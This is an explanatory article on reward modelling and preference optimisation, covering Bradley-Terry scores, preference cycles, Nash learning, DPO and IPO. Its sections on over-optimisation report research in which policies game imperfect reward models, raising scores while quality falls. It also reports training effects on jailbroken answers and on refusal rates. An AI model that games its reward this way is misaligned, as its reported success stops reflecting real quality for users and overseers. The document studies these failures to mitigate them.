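Pooling also breaks the multiplication rule. Suppose each group has the same gap between B and C as between A and B. The pooled gap is 0.45 at each step, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a gap of 0.90 between A and C, which means 71% of judges would prefer A. The groups' actual gaps between A and C are 6 and -2, and only 56% of judges prefer A. No single set of scores fits the pooled preferences, even though they contain no cycle and each group fits the model exactly.

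Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the judge's identity and the instruction the judge was following. A well-known dataset from Anthropic, for instance, combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Momentary errors also count, so almost all preference data has some hidden context.

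Their main example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. As an invented illustration, suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer worth 1 unit less to each of 80% of users and 10 units more to each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises the average value by 1.2 units. But 80% of the votes favour the answer that leaves it out, so the trained model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

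### The voting rule inside the loss

When a dataset compares every pair of answers equally often, the trained scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of being preferred to another answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for data with hidden context, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to Zermelo.

Training stops when the loss has zero slope with respect to every score. The slope for an answer's score is zero when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

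A model that gives each answer one score can rank an answer first even when most judges prefer another. Suppose 60% of judges rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows their preferences and the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model when each pair is compared equally often.

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
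| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. B therefore gets the highest score, 0.31 above A, although a clear majority prefers A to B and to C.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda counting favours broadly acceptable answers, and B is nobody's last choice. The traditional complaint is that this method rewards blandness over answers that some people love and others hate. Teams may also change the rule unintentionally by reducing each pair's votes to a majority label before training. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities an answer wins, and A comes first.

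Borda counting also gives judges a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive as a weakness of training on feedback. The incentive matters more when the judges are users with a stake in the assistant's behaviour than when they are contractors.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, much like the models that identified contested pairs somewhat better than ordinary score gaps did. Their model, trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, detected the hidden context without labels showing which half each comparison came from. A rule that marks down answers with widely spread scores then made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken answers, in which an assistant has been tricked into helping with something harmful.

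### What training recovers when the model is wrong

If no scores fit the judges' preferences, training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues found that the loss contains a KL divergence, which measures how far the model is from those preferences and weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. A badly predicted pair therefore adds little to the loss if it is rarely compared.

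If 45% of comparisons in the 80% cycle are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between C and A, the best gaps become 0.69 for both A over B and B over C. The model then predicts that 67% of judges prefer A to B and that 67% prefer B to C, where the true figure is 80% for each. It also predicts that 80% prefer A to C, where the true figure is 20%. The model has learned something, as its loss of 0.623 indicates, but its prediction for the rare pair, A and C, is backwards.

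How often each pair appears in the training data depends on which answers someone chose to sample. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model therefore depends on the policy that generated its training answers. An answer's score implicitly compares it with the other answers in the data.

In the 60-40 population, the order of A and B depends on how common C is, even though C has the lowest Borda count of the three. If both answers in each pair come from the same source, A has a higher Borda count than B when C makes up less than 20% of that source's answers, and B has the higher count when C is more common. A policy that learned to stop writing C could therefore reverse the order of A and B in the next round of training, even if the judges and their opinions stayed the same.

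Language models make this worse because they write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues call these answers approximate clones, and warn that the number of paraphrases in a sample depends as much on how the answers were generated and filtered as on what people prefer. Paraphrases are also harder to remove than exact duplicates.

If some set of scores does fit, the weights stop mattering. With enough data and a flexible enough scorer, training recovers the right probability for every pair that the dataset compares. Pukdee and colleagues also describe one kind of data that always fits: for each prompt, the chosen answer comes from one source and the rejected answer comes independently from another. The right score is then

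r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two sources write answer y. Suppose a strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The scores are 1.79, 0 and -1.79. The odds multiply perfectly, but no person has judged anything. The scores measure which model probably wrote each answer, so a good fit on such data is no evidence that human preferences follow the same rule.

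### The case for caring only about order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need correct probabilities. Any scores that rank the answers correctly are enough to find the best one, because changing the size of the gaps between scores without changing their order leaves the same answer on top. They compare this with neural-network classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though they are overconfident.

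If only the order of the answers matters, the paired loss is optional. An alternative is to split up the pairs, label every chosen answer "yes" and every rejected answer "no", and train an ordinary classifier on single answers. The log-odds of "yes" become the score. Engineers can then use any standard classifier, including decision trees, which do not fit easily into the paired setup.

They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering three language models with and without fine-tuning, two datasets, six levels of label noise and four amounts of data. In each test, the reward model being tested picked the answer it scored highest out of 500, and an existing reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, graded that answer. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better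 when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labellers disagree with one another far more than 10% of the time, which favours the classifiers, though disagreement does not always mean that a label is wrong.

A classifier distorts the size of the gaps between scores. In the running example, with equal numbers of each comparison, A is the chosen answer in 80.6% of its pairs, B in 50% and C in 19.4%, so a perfect classifier would score them 1.42, 0 and -1.42. The order is right, but the sigmoid of the gap between A and B is 0.806, while only 73.1% of judges prefer A to B. This makes no difference when picking the best of 500 answers, but it matters when predicting how many users will agree with the choice, or when training a policy by weighing score gaps against a KL penalty.

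The argument also holds only if a correct order exists. One existed in these experiments because the simulated judges all worked from one model's scores. When preferences form a real cycle, there is no correct order to recover. The classifier doesn't avoid the voting problem either. An answer's chance of being labelled "yes" is its average win rate, so the classifier would also rank B first in the 60-40 population.

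### How often cycles occur

Most preference datasets cannot show whether judges' preferences form cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests can detect a cycle only if the data include all three comparisons among some inconsistent trio. If each answer appears in only one pair, the data contain no trios. Rankings do not help much, because a judge who puts nine answers in order cannot record a cycle among them.

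To find out whether preferences form a cycle, a team has to pick some prompts with three answers and have judges vote on each pair separately. The usual tests assume there is no cycle, so failing to find one may only mean that there were too few votes. Toyoda's test assumes there is a cycle and rules it out only if the votes against it are strong enough. By its formula, about ten votes per pair would be enough for three answers if the observed shares matched the running example. If the majorities were only 55%, it would take about 420 votes per pair. Ruling out a cycle still does not show that odds multiply.

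Outside AI, researchers have reported cycles in psychology experiments and e-sports, and Singh and Davidov found persistent ones among NBA basketball teams. There is less evidence of cycles in people's judgements of AI answers. Dong and colleagues fitted scores to people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot replies, and measured the extra loss that no set of scores could remove. This extra loss grew as the scorer became able to tell more items apart, because each new distinction can expose another disagreement. In several cases, the total loss was lowest when the scorer made an intermediate number of distinctions. Dong and colleagues do not report what share of human preferences is cyclic.

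*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if every judge's ranking is equally likely to be any of the possible orders, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three answers and a very large number of judges, the chance of a cycle is about 9%. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60%. But real judges don't rank at random. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and such agreement makes cycles much rarer.

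AI judges are easier to test. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave cyclic preferences 10.8% of the time on answers from two common preference datasets. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Random error alone can account for the model's rate. A judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the gaps of 1, 1 and 2 from the running example, would produce a cycle in 12.7% of trios when voting once on each pair, so only repeated votes can distinguish a true cycle from random error.

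Other results suggest that many of these cycles come from close calls and poor judging. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements became less consistent as the models it was comparing became more similar, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured how often 20 models' own choices among Quora questions formed cycles, and found that more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of -0.67). Part of this correlation came from models that favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, and it was -0.60 without the worst of them.

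Better judges will not remove every cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model's answers can mix several consistent orderings, which form a cycle when pooled. Condorcet's paradox describes the same effect when the orderings come from different voters.

### Models that read both answers

The most direct way to allow cycles is to give the model both answers at once and have it predict which one judges prefer. It can then predict that judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Munos and colleagues add that such a model depends much less on how often each answer was sampled, because it learns about each pair separately.

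A model that reads pairs also takes more compute. Ranking nine answers takes nine runs of an ordinary reward model but 36 runs of a pairwise one. If the order of the answers affects the result, the engineer has to run each pair both ways, which makes 72 runs. The output is a table of probabilities, so someone still has to decide which answer is best. Choosing the one with the highest average win rate means using Borda counting again.

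General preference models avoid most of the extra computation by giving each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow. The gap between two answers is the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows of length about 1.27, spaced 120 degrees apart, give a gap of 1.386 between each answer and the next, which reproduces the 80% cycle. The model still runs once per answer, and swapping two answers still reverses the sign of the gap.

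But arrows are bad at representing an answer that beats all the others. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats A, B and C. Its arrow would have to be less than half a turn behind each of the other three, and no direction satisfies this when they point all round the circle. Longer lists can represent D in this case. However, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed list length, there is some cycle for which the lists cannot also represent an answer that beats all its members.

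They therefore add an ordinary score back in:

gap = (r_i - r_j) + cyclic part,

where the cyclic part comes from the arrows. D can now win by having a high score. The combined model did better than either of its parts on RewardBench 2, by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. This is a modest gain, and it says little about cycles, because RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, and correct answers do not lose to incorrect ones in a circle. The extra numbers may simply have made the scorer more flexible.

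### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. It can read both answers and name a winner, or assess and score each answer separately. Only the first method allows cycles. In both cases, training usually rewards the judge when its verdict matches the human label.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, found this kind of training unstable and often worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They returned to the Bradley-Terry likelihood instead. Their judge writes its thoughts on one answer, and then the question "Is this response good?" follows. The probability of "Yes" is the answer's strength, so

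P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The written reasoning complicates this because it varies between attempts, and the dataset does not label which reasoning is right. Each strength therefore has to be an average over many possible assessments. Suppose one assessment of A leads to a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and another leads to 0.3, while B always gets 0.2. A's strength is 0.6, and the probability that A is preferred is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Calculating the preference probability for each assessment and then averaging would give 0.71, which is a different model. Feng and colleagues estimate the correct gradient by sampling several assessments of each answer. As in ordinary reward-model training, each pair's influence is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being preferred. The earlier methods weighted every pair equally.

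Their judge consistently beat those methods on conversation, instruction following and mathematics. It still gives each answer one strength, so like any other scorer it cannot represent cyclic preferences. It can reason before scoring, which helps with answers that are hard to assess, but it has to write text about each answer to do so.

| Type of model | Runs needed to compare nine answers | Can represent a cycle |
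|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 9 | No |
| Reads both answers | 36, or 72 in both orders | Yes |
| General preference model, with or without a score | 9 | Yes |
| Generative judge, one answer at a time | 9 or more, with written reasoning | No |
| Generative judge, two answers at a time | 36 or 72, with written reasoning | Yes |

### Choosing a policy when no answer is best

When a preference model represents cycles, the policy has no score to maximise. Munos and colleagues instead propose looking for a policy whose answers judges prefer at least half the time against any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, and they call the method Nash learning from human feedback.

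In the 80% cycle, a policy that always writes A loses 80% of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes A, B and C with equal probability wins half its comparisons against any opponent. When one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always write that answer.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy also treats a divided population more fairly. They describe three kinds of judge in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises a reward model's score writes the same answer every time, but switches to a different one if one kind of judge goes from slightly rarer than the others to slightly more common. The Nash policy writes each answer about a third of the time in both cases, and its proportions change only slightly.

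To find such a policy, they generate two answers at each step, one from the current policy and one from a blend of the current and starting policies. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer wins. This takes more computing than scoring one answer, and Huang and colleagues list nine methods of this general kind, so there is no settled method. The mixture also has a drawback for users, since two people who ask the same question may get different answers. That is reasonable if the cycle reflects real differences in what people want, but if it only reflects errors in the preference model, some users will get worse answers for no reason.

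## Using the score gap to train an assistant

Once builders train a policy on a reward model's scores, the size of each gap determines how strongly the assistant comes to favour one answer over another. For one prompt, the training objective is

average score of the policy's answers - β × KL(π || π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is its starting version, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that maximises this objective:

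π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the total of π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the result, solve the equation for the score and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) - β × KL(π || π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

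For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, which leaves

new odds = starting odds × e^(gap / β).

In the running example, A scores 1.0 higher than B. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are e^2, or about 7.4, times the starting policy's. The table shows how often the ideal policy writes each answer if the starting policy writes all three equally often.

| β | A | B | C |
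|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If a reward model's gaps grow too wide, they therefore weaken the KL penalty, even if β stays the same. An engineer who divides the scores by a temperature to fix their calibration also has to divide β by that temperature to keep the same ideal policy.

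Builders can also use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. If A scores highest and the policy writes A, B and C equally often, the best of four samples is A unless all four are B or C, so the user gets A with probability 1 - (2/3)^4 = 0.80. This probability is the same whether A's score exceeds B's by 1.0 or by 0.001. The drawback is that the policy must write n answers to every request.

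### Small gaps can slow training down

A policy in training approaches the ideal one by small steps, and the size of the gaps affects how fast it gets there. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with the same exponential formula that converts scores into choice probabilities. The slope of the average score with respect to answer i's number is

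π(i) × (r_i - average score).

If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, the average score is 0.8 and the slopes are 0.333, 0 and -0.333. If the gaps were a hundred times smaller, the scorer would rank the answers just as well, but the slopes would be 0.003, 0 and -0.003.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by the variance in the scores of the policy's answers. This reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of -1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time under this bound ten times longer.

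Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In the example, it is 0.667 when the policy writes all three answers equally often, but 0.049 when it writes A 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly.

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using several reward models, and treated the score from another reward model as the true score. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.111. The true score rose more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the true score was 0.83, though this is a rough estimate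 because so few reward models were tested.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not have helped the accurate scorer, because the researchers had already put every scorer on a common scale. Its scores were close together on the answers this policy tended to write. High variance also does not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance publicly available reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true score did not rise to match. In longer runs with imperfect scorers, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

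### Large gaps on unfamiliar answers

A mistaken score does the most damage when the gap is large, because the ideal policy depends on the exponential of the gap. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is nonsense that the starting policy writes once in a million attempts. The reward model's training data contained nothing like it, and the model mistakenly scores it 9.8, which is 8 more than A. With β at 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of D over A by about 3,000, but D still makes up only 0.6% of its answers. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the multiplier to about 8.9 million, and D then makes up 96% of the answers.

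Best-of-n sampling is safer in this case. With four samples, the user sees D about four times in a million requests, no matter how high its score is. But as n grows, sampling also turns up more of the rare answers that the scorer overrates.

Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation: the policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised answers against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score fitted the formula

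gain = d × (a - b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = a / (2b) and back to zero at d = a / b, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

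Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the dataset, so doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to it. Under this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

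The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for √M. The first two fits are too close to choose between, but both imply steeply diminishing returns from more data. The judges were simulated, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the right budget for a real training run could differ.

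Over-optimisation is still a problem for newer methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes it across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows it, but the survey adds that each round brings a smaller improvement.

Staying close to the starting policy seems to matter more than keeping answers varied. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every version with the bonus over-optimised and failed to beat the starting policy, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They ran each setting only once, and the bonus was less harmful with both a smaller and a larger model.

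### Passing the scores through a sigmoid

One remedy is to limit how much any score can contribute. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then apply the sigmoid:

training reward = sigmoid(r - r_ref).

The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference answer, so it can never exceed 1. Early in training, the two answers score about the same. The sigmoid is steepest when the score gap is near zero, so a given improvement in score raises the reward most at this stage.

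With B as the reference answer, A's reward is 0.731, B's is 0.5 and D's is 0.9999. D's lead over A shrinks from 8 to 0.27. A's lead over B also shrinks, from 1.0 to 0.23, so builders need a smaller β to get the same effect on ordinary answers. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 100, but D still makes up less than 0.1% of its answers.

Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and had an AI judge compare its answers with those of the starting policy. After adjusting for length, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with unshaped scores and 70.8% with the sigmoid. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 did nearly as well, at 67.0%. The logarithm of the sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one, reached 47.6%, although that version also used a higher reference score.

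The sigmoid would probably help a well-tuned run less than it did here, where training on the unshaped scores failed almost completely. In the same setting, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the scores also reduced the problem. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which lacks PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from keeping the critic's training stable.

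However, shaping slows further improvement once the policy's answers are far better than the reference answers, because the rewards bunch together near 1 and their variance falls. For example, an answer that leads the reference by 5 gets a reward of 0.993, and one that leads by 6 gets 0.998.

### Training the policy directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the ideal policy and solve it for the score:

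r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up over every possible answer, which is impractical. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. The gap is then

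gap = β × (ℓ(chosen) - ℓ(rejected)),

and putting it into the pairwise loss gives

loss = -log sigmoid(β × (ℓ(chosen) - ℓ(rejected))).

Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the policy with the same logistic loss that fits a reward model, using β times the log-ratio as the score. The gradient also has the same form, but here it pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one.

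The policy starts as an exact copy of the starting model, so every log-ratio and every gap is zero, and the first loss is 0.693. Checking for this value is a stricter test here than for a reward model, because any other first loss suggests that the two models aren't identical or that the code computes their probabilities differently.

When β is small, the policy's two log-ratios have to differ by a lot to produce an ordinary score gap. A 90% preference has log-odds of 2.197, so with β at 0.1 the log-ratios have to differ by 2.197 / 0.1 = 21.97, which multiplies the odds between the answers by about 3.5 billion. The change per token can still be small, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the chosen answer about 6% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 5% less probable.

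DPO has become common because it is simple to run. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or its variants. In theory, DPO and reward-model training lead to the same ideal policy when they use the same data and β and the best scores are finite. But a reward model can score the policy's new answers during training, while ordinary DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models.

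### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio is -10 and the rejected answer's is -32. With β at 0.1, the gap is 2.2 and the loss is 0.105, but the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to produce the chosen answer than it was at the start of training. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may not appear in the data.

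Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became more probable.

The paper's explanation depends on how a language model chooses a word. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for every word, and it gives higher probability to words whose vectors point in a similar direction to its hidden state. A training step moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including much of their negative meaning. The remaining direction can be closer to the vector for "Yes" than to the vector for "No".

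The same effect can undo safety training. When the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar hidden states prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term to the training objective that rewards imitation of the chosen answers. But this filter could also remove pairs whose answers differ only in one decisive detail.

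### One-sided labels and a bounded target

If every recorded vote on a pair favours the same answer, the gap that minimises the loss is infinite, as it is for a reward model. In DPO, this gap corresponds to an infinite difference between log-ratios. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore has no effect on the final policy.

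β still affects how quickly the policy gets there. At a log-ratio difference of 22, the push is 0.1 if β is 0.1, but less than a billionth if β is 1. In a short training run, a larger β therefore does keep the policy closer to its starting version.

A separate reward model, which DPO lacks, offers some protection because builders normally stop training it while its gaps are still moderate. If the gap between two answers is 3 and β is 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 400 and no more.

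Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces log-odds with plain probabilities. An answer's reward is its average probability of being preferred to answers from the source that produced the dataset. This reward is always between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect. The corresponding loss for a preference pair is

loss = (ℓ(chosen) - ℓ(rejected) - 1/(2β))².

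With β at 0.1, the target for the log-ratio difference is 5. If the difference goes above 5, the next training step reduces it. When judges disagree, some votes raise the difference and others lower it, so the best difference is smaller. If a fraction p of judges prefer the first answer, the best difference for that pair considered on its own is (2p - 1) / (2β).

| Judges who prefer the first answer | Best log-ratio difference in DPO (β = 0.1) | Best log-ratio difference in IPO (β = 0.1) |
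|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

A drawback of the bounded target is that it is the same for every pair with one recorded vote, whether the chosen answer was slightly or far better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds that the target may be too small to correct the starting model. If that model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, a log-ratio difference of 5 reduces this to about 7 times. The loss for the pair is then zero, although the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer.

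IPO also doesn't stop the chosen answer from becoming less probable. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains, the loss controls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not either probability itself. Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in the chosen answer's probability when they repeated their one-word experiments with IPO.

The original evidence for IPO came from problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. In those tests, the policy trained with DPO did not depend on the starting policy at any value of β, while the one trained with IPO stayed closer to it as β increased. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) has since adapted IPO for safety training, on the grounds that DPO's unlimited scores can overwhelm the KL penalty.

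Other work has found that IPO's results depend on which answers the dataset contains, because IPO relies on each answer's average chance of being preferred, known as its Borda count. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's best policy that includes the sampling frequencies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports a small test with three pairs of answers, one with 50 comparisons and the other two with five each. Both DPO and IPO put the answers in the wrong order, while the paper's own method kept the right order.

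A simpler way to limit the gap is to stop training on a pair once its answers are far enough apart. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap using the average log-probability per token, without comparing the policy to a starting model. Its loss is zero once the chosen answer leads by a set margin, so a pair above the margin has no effect on training, whereas IPO would narrow its gap. Raising the margin first improved the policy's answers, then made them worse. At the best setting, about half the pairs had no effect on any given update, which suggests that much of the extra separation DPO would produce is unnecessary.

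Lambert thinks the choice among these losses matters far less than the choice of starting model and data. A team whose DPO gaps keep growing might therefore look for one-sided or near-duplicate pairs and shorten the training run before switching to another loss.
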